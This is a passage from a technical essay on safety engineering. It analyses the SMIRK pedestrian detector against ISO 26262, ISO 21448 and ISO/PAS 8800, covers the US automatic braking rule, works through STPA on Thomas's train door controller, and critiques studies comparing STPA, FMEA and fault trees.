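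The network alone exceeded the limit on false positives. The filter fixed this, and Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. But the last row of the table uses a more lenient limit than the requirement it is supposed to test. The requirement is that 99% of sequences contain at most one miss, so only 1% may contain more. With the filter, 2.3% did, which is within the table's limit but violates the requirement as written.

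The filter also raised the number of times SMIRK missed a pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, and 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses involved the construction worker. Borg and colleagues do not report his miss rate at that distance separately. If the three figures appeared in about equally many images, his rate was 8–9%, above the 7% limit. The average for all three was 3.2%, below the limit, because SMIRK rarely missed the businesswoman or the child at that distance. The filter probably rejected the construction worker because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training data, but Borg and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

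The test engineers then ran the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25, including the four with the construction worker. It never braked in the 13 scenarios with cubes and other basic shapes. When the engineers repeated the scenarios with small random changes, the outcomes were the same.

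Even so, the car hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. In one, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the brakes barely slowed the car before the impact. The car still met the system requirement, which is only that braking must start. It would have violated a requirement not to hit pedestrians, and the developers would then have had to consider a lower speed limit or earlier detection.

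### A dangerous system with nothing broken

When SMIRK misses the construction worker, its hardware may be working correctly and its code may do what the programmers intended. The miss is also within its specification, which allows a miss rate of up to 7%. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it does not deal well with this kind of miss.

ISO 21448 fills the gap by covering the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes two types of functional insufficiency that lead to the hazards it covers. An insufficiency of specification means the engineers specified the wrong behavior, such as too little braking in some scenario. The Mars Polar Lander's software requirements had the same defect. A performance insufficiency means the system isn't good enough at what it is supposed to do, as when a detector finds too few obstacles.

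*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that an insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only under a triggering condition, such as low sun or, in SMIRK's case, perhaps work clothes. Without one, the insufficiency may do no harm for years. Analysts therefore need to look for triggering conditions outside the car as well as faults inside it. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers but excludes deliberate attacks.

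The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an adult crosses in daylight and SMIRK brakes | Area 2: someone lies on the road, a case SMIRK's developers excluded |
| Unknown | Area 4: someone wears a coat nobody tested, and SMIRK recognises them anyway | Area 3: before the tests, the filter rejects a construction worker |

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes identifying a hazard as moving it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it as moving it from area 2 to area 1. The tests would have moved the construction worker to area 2 if someone had looked at his results separately. The developers could then try to move him to area 1 by adding more kinds of clothing to the training data.

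The two hazardous areas require different evidence. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly, whereas for unknown scenarios they must show by statistical testing that the risk is low enough. This is a strength of the standard, because it does not rely on a complete list of hazards. But it then requires an estimate of how many unknown hazards remain, which is difficult to make.

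SMIRK's simulator was poorly suited to finding unknown hazards because, as Borg and colleagues note, its scenes contain only what they scripted. A test drive on a real road could reveal cases nobody had anticipated, such as a person in a costume or a cyclist pushing a bicycle. Structured analysis can also help. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes an approach that uses STPA to derive requirements for learned perception and connects them to triggering conditions.

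The operating domain also limits what the evidence can show. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) describes ISO 21448 as well suited to trained models within a given operating domain, but fog or nightfall can take a car out of that domain mid-journey. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that the response should be acceptably safe even when this happens at short notice. SMIRK's developers first gave the filter the whole camera image, which looked promising for detecting fog and nightfall. They abandoned this because the filter could not pick out small objects against so much background. The final version examines only the area around the detected object, which makes it less suited to detecting when the car has left its operating domain.

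### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 were written for vehicle systems in general. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and is meant to be used alongside them. *PAS* stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites the editions ISO 26262:2018, ISO 21448:2022 and ISO/PAS 8800:2024.

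Engineers first decide which parts of a system ISO 26262 still covers. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) does this for a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The AI system falls under ISO/PAS 8800, which gives it its own development cycle and safety requirements. The paper leaves out ISO 21448 because the battery system has no complex sensors. A pedestrian detector depends on a camera, so it would need all three documents.

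ISO/PAS 8800 also broadens the basis for the requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what they should draw on, including the safety requirements assigned to the AI system, a definition of its possible inputs, and insufficiencies discovered during use. With this last source, a hazard found on the road can become a new requirement.

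But ISO/PAS 8800 does not explain how to derive a number like 93%. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and other targets for the AI component. The paper objects that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions while the driver remains available to take over.

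A simple version of the missing calculation is

$$m \le \frac{T}{N},$$

where $N$ is how often per hour a driver fails to prevent an imminent collision with a pedestrian, so that only the system can help, $T$ is the highest acceptable rate of such collisions that the system misses, and $m$ is the share of these encounters it may miss. With invented numbers, if $N$ is once in 100,000 hours and $T$ is once in 10 million hours, then $m$ is at most 1%. Both inputs are hard to estimate, and choosing $T$ is partly a political question. Still, a limit derived like this would have some connection to the people it is supposed to protect.

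*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 both offer incomplete solutions for language models in cars. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which concerns whether a model pursues what people want.

### The American braking rule in 2026

Governments can also set requirements for the whole car and leave the network's design to the manufacturer. In May 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that vehicles must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 miles per hour (72 km/h). SMIRK's speed limit is almost the same, but its operating domain excludes darkness.

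On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems struggle at high speeds and in low light. In ISO 21448 terms, low light is a known triggering condition that manufacturers have not yet dealt with.

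Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety advocacy group that calls the change an unnecessary delay and a further danger to road users. The car industry had sued to block the rule, which it considers practically impossible to meet with available technology. In Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, the head of the industry's association warns that cars built to the current rule would behave erratically. This is the same conflict between missed pedestrians and ghost braking, since making a given detector more sensitive to reduce misses usually causes more false alarms.

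FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the proposal also includes procedures to verify that a braking system can detect its own malfunctions and warn the driver. These would help with a broken camera, but not with a working detector that misses someone in the dark, because the system would have no malfunction to detect.

Another American proposal affects the ratings themselves. The Brake Report describes plans to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. SMIRK's developers rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver could brake. If that means C1, and the event is also S3 and E3, the sum is 7, which gives ASIL A. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3 unless the pedestrian can jump aside, so the sum rises to 9, which gives ASIL C, even though the detector is the same.

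### What a percentage leaves out

A requirement for a pedestrian detector is hard to write without a number. No trained detector finds every pedestrian, so every network would fail a requirement to detect all of them, and the requirement would not help a developer choose between networks. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* argues that machine learning needs quantitative requirements in addition to the qualitative ones in ISO 26262. But replacing "do not hit pedestrians" with a percentage loses information that matters for safety.

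A per-image miss rate doesn't show how the misses are distributed over time. Suppose a network misses 7% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing someone in five images in a row, or half a second at ten images per second, is $0.07^5$, less than two in a million. If the network instead misses 7% of people in every image and always sees the rest, the probability is 7%. Both networks have the same miss rate, but only a car using the second would regularly hit people. This is the common-cause problem from the fault tree, because a coat that causes a miss in one image can also cause misses in the other four.

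SMIRK's requirement on five-image sequences partly addresses this. However, once its filter rejects an object, that object stays rejected, whatever later images show. A single mistaken rejection can therefore disable the emergency brake for the rest of an encounter.

A percentage also depends on who is in the test set. With fewer images of the construction worker, the same network would have scored better. The eight figures included only one child, a boy, and no woman in work clothes. With the filter, SMIRK missed 226 of the 1,031 pedestrians (22%) who were only partly in view at the edge of the image, but this group was too small to affect the average much.

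The score may also count different errors from those in the hazard analysis. Borg and colleagues count a detection as correct only if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover. If the network finds a distant child but draws the box badly, the detection counts as a false positive, even though braking for the child would be right. About half of the network's 330 false positives within 80 metres were children, and the rest were pyramids.

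This overstates the filter's benefit. Within 80 metres, the filter removed 307 false positives and added 2,762 misses, or nine missed pedestrians for every false positive avoided. Some of the detections counted as false positives were real children. The numerical requirements allowed this trade-off because both error rates ended up below their limits, so nobody had to decide whether it was worth making, even though the hazard analysis had rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard.

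Developers could reduce these losses by setting limits for each group of pedestrians and counting missed encounters rather than missed images. With a separate 7% limit for each pedestrian figure, SMIRK would probably have failed on the construction worker. Developers should also keep the original constraint and test the whole car against it, since the two collisions in the simulator do not appear in any of the detection scores.

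## Train doors: deriving constraints with STPA

SMIRK's filter could reject a pedestrian while every part of the car worked as designed. A fault tree that lists only broken parts would not show this, but STPA is based on the assumption that accidents can happen this way. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) demonstrates the method on an automatic train door controller, which is small enough for a reader to check the tables by hand.

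### Accidents in which nothing fails

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older methods, including fault trees, treat an accident as the end of a chain of failures, so engineers try to make parts more reliable or put barriers between the events. In STAMP, an accident happens because the system did not enforce a safety constraint. A broken part can cause this, but so can a missing requirement, late feedback or two conflicting commands.

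Thomas counts a component as failed only when it does not meet its requirements. Software that follows bad requirements therefore hasn't failed, even if it destroys the vehicle. In the first chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013), Leveson adds that such software can be perfectly reliable, in that it always does the same thing given the same inputs. She distinguishes component failure accidents from component interaction accidents, which arise from how working parts affect each other.

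One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Leveson and Thomas suggest that its software requirements did not mention the false signals from the landing legs because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage of the descent. The software engineers started it early to even out the load on the processor. The omission and the early start were both sensible, but together they caused the lander to crash. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*, it would have hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour (80 km/h).

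This explanation is probably right, but nobody can confirm it. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* reports that the review board found "compelling evidence" of a premature engine shutdown but had no flight data to support it. The board considered six other causes plausible, including damage to the heat shield from a micrometeoroid.

Whether any component failed also depends on how failure is defined. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) attributes the loss to missing code and inadequate testing, which sounds like a software failure. Both descriptions fit the same facts but suggest different remedies. Checking the program against its requirements would not have revealed the missing line, because the requirements did not call for it, but a test with realistic signals from the legs might have revealed it.

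### Losses, hazards and a control loop

The first step of STPA is to define the losses and hazards. Thomas considers three ways the doors could injure someone: a person could fall out of the train, be hit by a closing door, or be trapped inside during an emergency. He derives three hazards:

- H-1: The doors close while someone is standing between them.
- H-2: The doors open while the train is in motion or outside a station.
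- H-3: People on board cannot get out in an emergency.

Inverting these hazards gives three safety constraints, but two of them conflict. If a train stops in a tunnel because of a fire, the constraint from H-2 requires the doors to stay closed and the constraint from H-3 requires them to open. Thomas later resolves this by judging that the doors of a stopped train should open in an emergency. This is reasonable, but it makes an exception to H-2 that is missing from the list of hazards.

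The second step is to draw the control structure. Here it is a single loop in which the controller sends commands to a motor that moves the doors, and sensors send information back. The controller has four commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. Its process model is its stored picture of the situation, and the hazards determine what this must include. H-1 involves a person in the doorway, so the controller needs to know whether the doorway is clear. For H-2 and H-3, it also needs to know whether the train is moving, whether it is aligned with a platform and whether there is an emergency.

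Engineers can use this to check a design before working out its details. The process model must include every variable that can make a command dangerous, and the controller needs a source of information about each one. If the diagram shows no path for information about a fire to reach the door controller, the design is already inadequate.

The arrows in the diagram represent commands and information, regardless of whether wires or radio links carry them. An "open" arrow means only that the controller can send the command, and the doors may stay closed even if it does.

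### Four ways a command can be unsafe

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for unsafe control actions of four types. For "open doors", Thomas's examples include:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The controller opens the doors while the train is moving | H-2 |
| Withheld | The controller does not open the doors when the train is stopped and there is an emergency | H-3 |
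| Mistimed | The controller opens the doors more than X seconds after the train stops in an emergency | H-3 |
| Wrong duration | The controller stops opening the doors too soon during an emergency stop | H-3 |

The last row applies only if "open" is a command that continues until the doors are fully open. If "stop opening" is a separate command, the same mistake appears as "stop opening" given too early.

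Every entry must include the context that makes the command dangerous, because a command that was always dangerous would not be in the design. "Too early" is usually too vague. In another of Thomas's examples, a robotic arm on a space station captures a visiting vehicle "too early". "While the vehicle's thrusters are on" is more useful to engineers, because they can build a system that checks the thrusters.

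Leveson and Thomas do not prove in the handbook that the four types are complete, but a short argument supports the claim. In any given context, a controller either gives a command or does not, and Thomas's formal version of the method has only these two types. The other two, mistiming and wrong duration, are special cases of giving the command. The handbook treats errors in the size or direction of a command, such as braking too weakly or on one side only, as subcategories of giving the command rather than as a fifth type.

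So the claim is correct but weak, because any command is either given or not given. That division does not ensure that an analyst will think of the dangerous cases. Thomas mentions in a footnote that early applications of STPA did not include "applied too long". He and his colleagues added it in 2011, after a more systematic procedure revealed hazardous commands they had missed. The broad division already covered this case, since a command that lasts too long is still a command given in a dangerous context, but analysts overlooked it. Thomas reports that analysts also often find more when "too early" and "too late" are separate headings.

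The four types also cover only commands, but a door can open by itself because of a faulty motor. In his 2013 list, Thomas put a command that is "not followed" under the first type, while the 2018 handbook leaves such cases to the fourth step. Even then, the control structure diagram may leave out causes that don't involve commands or information. Leveson and Thomas note that it does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire spreads.

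### Eight contexts for one command

Thomas finds the dangerous contexts systematically by listing combinations of variable values in a context table. With three yes/no variables, "open doors" has $2^3=8$ contexts. The table below shows his judgements in full for these variables.

| Moving? | Aligned with platform? | Emergency? | Is opening hazardous? | Is not opening hazardous? | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
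| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Keep closed |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Keep closed |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Keep closed |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Keep closed |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Open |
| No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Open |
| No | No | No | Yes | No | Keep closed |
| No | Yes | No | No | No | Free choice |

Opening is hazardous in five contexts and not opening in two, which gives two constraints:

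1. The controller must not open the doors while the train is moving, or while it is away from a platform and there is no emergency.
2. The controller must open the doors when the train is stopped and there is an emergency.

Thomas writes his requirements as tables, but temporal logic is more compact. Let $m$ mean that the train is moving, $a$ that it is aligned with a platform, $e$ that there is an emergency, and $o$ that the controller is commanding the doors to open. The symbol $\neg$ means "not", $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or", and $\rightarrow$ means "if … then". $\mathbf{G}$ means that what follows is true at every moment. The constraints become

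$$\mathbf{G}\big((m\lor(\neg a\land\neg e))\rightarrow\neg o\big)$$

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\neg m\land e)\rightarrow o\big).$$

No real controller can satisfy the second formula, because it requires the command at the very instant the train stops. A version with a time limit is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\neg m\land e)\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{\le X}(o\lor m\lor\neg e)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{F}_{\le X}$ means "at some moment within the next $X$ seconds". The terms $m$ and $\neg e$ cancel the duty to open if the train moves off or the emergency ends before the deadline. Without them, the formula could require the doors to open while the train was moving again. But they also create a loophole: if the emergency condition disappears briefly every few seconds, the doors never have to open.

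### Two rules out of 256

Thomas defines a hazardous control action as a combination of four elements, $(SC,T,CA,Co)$, that can cause at least one hazard on the list. $SC$ is the source controller, $T$ is the type (provided or not provided), $CA$ is the control action and $Co$ is the context. One example is (door controller, provided, open doors, train is moving).

He then defines three functions, each of which is either true or false:

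- $HP(H,SC,CA,Co)$ is true if hazard $H$ results when the controller gives the command in this context.
- $HNP(H,SC,CA,Co)$ is true if hazard $H$ results when the controller does not give it.
- $R(SC,CA,Co)$ is true if the requirements tell the controller to give the command.

The first two record the results of the hazard analysis, and $R$ is the set of requirements that a computer program can generate from them. For every hazard, controller, command and context, $R$ must satisfy

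$$HP(H,SC,CA,Co)\Rightarrow\neg R(SC,CA,Co)$$

$$HNP(H,SC,CA,Co)\Rightarrow R(SC,CA,Co).$$

In words, the requirements must never call for a command when giving it is hazardous, and must always call for it when withholding it is hazardous.

For the doors, $R$ assigns "open" or "don't open" to each of the eight contexts. Only two of the $2^8=256$ possible assignments satisfy both conditions. They differ in whether the doors open when the train is stopped at a platform and there is no emergency.

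Even a short safety constraint can therefore leave an engineer very little freedom. The aircraft separation constraint leaves route, altitude and speed open, but the door constraints determine whether to give this command in seven of eight contexts. Thomas's own table for not opening the doors adds a fourth variable, whether someone is in the doorway. If someone is, and the train is stopped at a platform, the doors must open again. With that variable, the analysis determines what to do in 15 of 16 contexts.

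The safety constraints still permit two rules. One opens the doors at platforms, while the other opens them only in emergencies, so passengers can't get off at their stops. Both count as safe because the list of hazards does not include inconvenience. Thomas therefore adds a function that describes what the system is supposed to achieve, and the requirement to let passengers off at platforms rules out the second. The full behavioural specification for the command here consists of the two safety constraints and one sentence about its purpose.

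### A train on the next track

Suppose a train stops between stations because of a fire, and another train is approaching on the next track. Passengers may step out in front of the other train if the doors open, but they remain in the fire if the doors stay closed. Thomas's example doesn't include this situation, but his method can represent it with one more yes/no variable, $t$, for whether a train is approaching on the next track.

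The table doubles to 16 contexts. The extra variable changes nothing in most of them. At a platform, for instance, passengers can leave on the platform side. But if a train is stopped and unaligned in an emergency while another train is approaching, opening the doors and keeping them closed are both hazardous. The first table had only one row for stopped, unaligned trains in an emergency, and it specified opening the doors. The conflict didn't appear there because that row covered both clear and occupied tracks.

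Thomas has a consistency check for such cases:

$$HP(H_1,SC,CA,Co)\Rightarrow\neg HNP(H_2,SC,CA,Co).$$

If giving a command causes any hazard $H_1$, then withholding it in the same context must not cause any hazard $H_2$. Where this check fails, no $R$ can satisfy the two earlier conditions. A program can find the conflict, but only after someone has added the variable. Thomas derives variables from hazards, so someone must first have thought of passengers being hit by another train, which does not appear in any of his three hazards.

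The conflict can still lead to a useful requirement. The new constraint is that the doors must stay closed when $\neg m\land\neg a\land e\land t$ is true, while the old one is that they must open. Both can hold only if this combination never occurs:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\neg m\land\neg a\land e\land t).$$

The door controller cannot ensure this, but the signalling system can help by stopping traffic on the next track as soon as a train reports an emergency. Trains take time to stop, so the dangerous combination could still occur, and engineers would have to decide what the doors do until traffic has stopped. The door controller would also need information about other trains, which the original control structure did not provide.

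Thomas handles a conflict in his own example in much the same way. During a fire on a moving train, closed doors trap people near the fire, but his table marks only opening the doors as hazardous. He proposes applying the brakes and letting passengers move to other cars, both of which are measures outside the door controller.

His study of a nuclear power plant suggests that such conflicts also occur in real designs. It analyzes a valve on the pipe that carries steam away from a steam generator. Closing the valve isolates a leak but also stops the reactor's normal cooling, so other systems have to take over. The table has four yes/no variables: a ruptured tube in the steam generator, a leak in the water supply pipe, a leak in the steam pipe, and whether the other cooling systems are adequate. In seven of the 16 contexts, both closing the valve and leaving it open are hazardous.

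All seven contexts combine inadequate backup cooling with at least one leak or rupture. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas reports that earlier safety analyses may not have examined these contexts for this valve. He tentatively suggests leaving the valve open if only the tube has ruptured, and closing it in the other six contexts. Existing controllers did not account for the state of the backup systems and might close the valve after any rupture. Thomas stresses that experts would need to review his choices. The example is therefore evidence that the table helps analysts find important questions, but it does not establish that the existing designs were wrong.

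### What the table makes complete

A program can list every combination of controller, command and context if it is given the hazards, the controllers, each controller's commands, the relevant variables and their possible values. Thomas points out that this list must contain all the hazardous control actions, so engineers only have to remove the harmless combinations and examine the timing of the rest.

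This guarantees completeness only relative to the five inputs. The eight-row table contained every combination of moving, aligned and emergency, but it did not cover the approaching train. Thomas acknowledges that the approach "still relies on the user's ability to identify the relevant context variables and values". Engineers must also judge which combinations are hazardous, because a complete and accurate model of the system rarely exists early in development.

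Adding variables makes the analysis more complete but more laborious. Each yes/no variable doubles the table, so $n$ variables give $2^n$ contexts. Four give 16, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. At the level of individual sensors, Thomas's door controller has ten inputs, including three speed sensors, two platform sensors and a light curtain across the doorway. He prints only part of that table and says it would be unreasonable to ask engineers to analyse it by reading.

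He suggests several ways to keep the work manageable:

- Combine rows in which a variable makes no difference. Once the train is moving, for example, nothing else affects whether the doors should stay closed. This shortens his 16-row table for not opening the doors to six rows.
- Use broad variables, such as "emergency" for fire, smoke and toxic gas.
- Divide continuous quantities into a few ranges. The ranges must cover everything: "open" and "closed" leave out a partly open door.
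- Let software fill in the table from general rules. Thomas has produced tables with hundreds of rows this way, and software can detect contradictory or missing rules.
- Analyse a small table first, then let software generate the detailed one from definitions that connect the sensors to the broad variables.

Each simplification depends on a judgement that some differences don't matter. Thomas defines an emergency as a condition that requires evacuation, but the detailed table lists keeping the doors closed as hazardous whenever smoke is detected on a stopped train. If the smoke comes from a tunnel outside, opening the doors may let more in.

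The speed sensors can also disagree. In the rows Thomas prints, two sensors show that the train has stopped and the third shows that it is moving. The table treats the train as moving, so it does not require the doors to open even if there is toxic gas. If the third sensor is broken, passengers are trapped in a stationary train full of gas. Requiring only two of the three sensors to agree would avoid this, but the doors could then open on a moving train if two sensors wrongly showed zero speed. Neither rule is safe in every case, and the table does not show when sensor readings are wrong.

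### How the constraints could still fail

In STPA's fourth step, the analyst identifies loss scenarios by asking why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not have the intended effect. This includes finding out why a controller might act on wrong information.

Thomas first considers cases where the controller gives a safe command but the doors don't carry it out. In his scenario S-1, the controller commands the doors to open, but they stay closed. Possible causes are a fire that disables the motor, or a door that jams after closing on an object. These lead to the design requirements that the motor must withstand the fire and the door must not jam when it hits something. An analyst can write both requirements without assigning a probability to either cause.

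Thomas looks for errors in the process model that could lead to unsafe commands. In scenario S-4, an emergency occurs but the door controller does not receive the signal. A sensor may have stopped working after years without an emergency, battery fumes may overwhelm a gas sensor, or the sensor may be the wrong type for this kind of emergency. His proposed requirements include regular testing and replacement of the sensor, and a manual emergency lever.

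Knowing which errors are dangerous also helps engineers choose how equipment should fail. If the controller wrongly registers the train as aligned with a platform, it may open the doors above the track. The opposite error is usually only inconvenient, unless someone is caught in the doorway. Thomas therefore recommends that platform sensors indicate "not aligned" when they fail, and that the controller treat a missing signal the same way.

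However, Thomas's 17 scenarios omit one of the most dangerous errors, in which the controller registers a moving train as stopped. In his table of process model errors, Thomas writes that the doors might open on a moving train because the controller "incorrectly believes train is moving". This must be a slip, since that error would keep the doors closed. The slip carries over into the 14 feedback scenarios he derives from the table. Several describe a stopped train that the controller treats as moving, but none describes the reverse.

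Thomas says software could compute the table of process model errors automatically, which would probably have avoided the slip. But software cannot supply most of the physical causes, such as the battery fumes. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for this step, partly so that reviewers can check the scenarios for gaps. For the doors, a reviewer could find the missing scenario by taking each variable and asking what happens if the controller has it wrong in either direction.

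## Comparisons of hazard analysis methods and analysts

Thomas overlooked a dangerous error in a door controller that is small enough to analyse by hand. Larger systems give analysts more chances to overlook something, so engineers want to know which method misses the fewest hazards. Leveson and Thomas claim in their handbook that in every comparison, analysts using STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods had produced and many more, with much less time and money. As evidence, they cite presentations at STPA workshops.

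Besides fault trees, the older methods include failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts ask how each component could fail and what would follow. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team looks for ways the system could deviate from its intended design.

In *An STPA Primer*, Leveson gives a theoretical reason for the handbook's claim. STPA's accident model includes component failures, so an analyst using STPA can find everything that the older methods can. But analysts may still overlook hazards that a method allows them to find. The handbook's claim is about what analysts did find, so only comparisons of their results can support it.

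### The evidence from STPA's developers

The best-designed comparison in the primer comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation for the electricity industry. Experts applied fault trees, event trees, HAZOP, FMEA, STPA and a few other methods to a real nuclear power plant design. They did not know that an accident had already happened at a plant of this design. Only the STPA analysis contained the scenario behind the accident.

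This is real evidence for STPA. Suppose there had been only five methods, each with the same probability $q$ of finding the accident, independently of the others. The probability that STPA alone would find it is

$$q(1-q)^4,$$

which is never more than about 8%. With more methods, it is even lower. But the test involved only one accident, and whoever applied STPA may have been a better analyst than the rest. Leveson does not report how many scenarios each expert listed or how far the lists overlapped, so the comparison cannot show that STPA found everything the other methods did.

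EPRI's research on digital control systems also led to the more modest conclusion that no single method could deal with all their hazards. In response, Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, developed a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees. This suggests that STPA does not make fault trees redundant, although engineers may also want fault trees to calculate probabilities.

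Another of Leveson's examples is a blood gas analyser, a medical device that the FDA had recalled after a serious incident. The original FMEA took a team a year and produced 75 hazardous scenarios, but missed the one that led to the recall. One person later spent two weeks on an STPA and found 175 scenarios, nine of which led to the behaviour that led to the recall.

Hindsight bias complicates this comparison. People who know how an accident happened tend to overestimate how easily they would have foreseen it, and that knowledge can also shape a hazard analysis. An analyst who has read about passengers stepping in front of another train will add a variable for traffic on the next track, which Thomas's door example lacked. Leveson does not state that the STPA analyst was unaware of the recall, and the original FMEA team could not have known about it.

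The two totals are also hard to compare. An FMEA analyst might have recorded the behaviour behind the recall as one failure, while the STPA analyst described nine ways it could occur. Part of the difference between 75 and 175 may therefore come from how finely each analyst divided the same problems.

According to Leveson, STPA found everything in the official analyses of a Japanese cargo spacecraft and an air traffic procedure, and more. These two cases support the handbook's claim most directly. However, Leveson does not say whether the STPA analysts could read the official analyses first. If they could, covering the same scenarios would have been fairly easy.

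In 2003, two people spent three months applying STPA to the American missile defence system, which had already been through the standard analyses. They found so many ways it could launch a missile by accident that deployment was delayed by six months. This delay is a more convincing measure of success than a count of scenarios, because engineers evidently took the findings seriously. But nobody repeated the older methods for comparison, and a second analysis with any method might have found something new.

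### An experiment with students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees under more equal conditions. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each task.

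Each group used every method once and analysed every system once, so an unusually good group would have helped all three methods equally. But the experiment produced only nine reports, one for each combination of method and system. The table shows the averages.

| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 |
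| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 |

The groups using STPA reported the most software safety requirements and the widest variety. They also took the longest, which contradicts the handbook's claim about time, at least for beginners. Per minute, they still reported about 10% more requirements than the groups using FMEA and 45% more than those using fault trees.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the numbers in the first column "recall", but this word normally has a different meaning. If $T$ is the set of all real hazards and $F$ is the set an analyst found, then

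$$\text{recall}=\frac{|F\cap T|}{|T|},$$

which is the share of real hazards that the analyst found. Nobody knows $T$, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided by the total number of requirements that the students reported. The three shares add up to 100%. Either the lists had nothing in common, or the researchers counted a requirement again whenever another method produced it. In the latter case, three groups with identical and perfect lists would each score 33%. The column therefore shows who wrote down more, and it cannot show whether the STPA groups found what the others found.

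The second column is more informative about missed hazards. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types, such as those dealing with missing input or wrong output. If the STPA groups had found every type that the other groups found, they would have scored 100% instead of 70%. The lower score is evidence against the handbook's claim, unless the researchers pooled the types from all three systems, because some types may then not have applied to every system.

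None of these measures shows whether a requirement was correct or important. The participants were also beginners, so the results may not carry over to professionals.

### Two analyses of one collision-avoidance system

Comparing which hazards two methods identify is more useful than comparing how many. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) did this for a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21. Sulaman and colleagues matched the entries and counted 30 distinct hazards, eight of which appeared only in the FMEA.

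The study's diagram shows 13 shared hazards and nine that only STPA found. Its full list gives 11 for STPA alone, because two of the STPA hazards are broad enough to cover two FMEA entries each. With either count, STPA missed hazards that the FMEA found, which contradicts the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods find. Five of the six failures with the highest severity rating in the FMEA had no counterpart in the STPA list.

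However, the matching is doubtful in places:

| FMEA entry | Closest or matched STPA entry | Judgement of Sulaman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and camera give wrong output | The object detection system sends wrong input | Different hazards |
| The automatic brake does not activate | The brake signal is missing | Different hazards |
| The system restarts frequently | The signal to apply the brakes is missing | Same hazard |
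| An attacker impersonates a measuring device | None | Found only by FMEA |

The entries in the first two rows look like the same problems in different words. Merging them would reduce the hazards unique to FMEA from eight to six, and matching entries more loosely could reduce the number further. The attacker would still be unique to FMEA, since nothing in the STPA list resembles it. So the FMEA found at least one hazard that the STPA missed, but probably fewer than eight.

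The attack also shows how hard it is to weigh hazards against each other. FMEA multiplies ratings from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. The attack received the highest severity rating but the lowest probability rating, so its score was $5\times1\times3=15$, the lowest in the FMEA. A simple count avoids these judgements, but it gives a missing collision warning the same weight as a failure to detect obstacles at all. The STPA analysis rated the missing warning negligible because the car would still brake.

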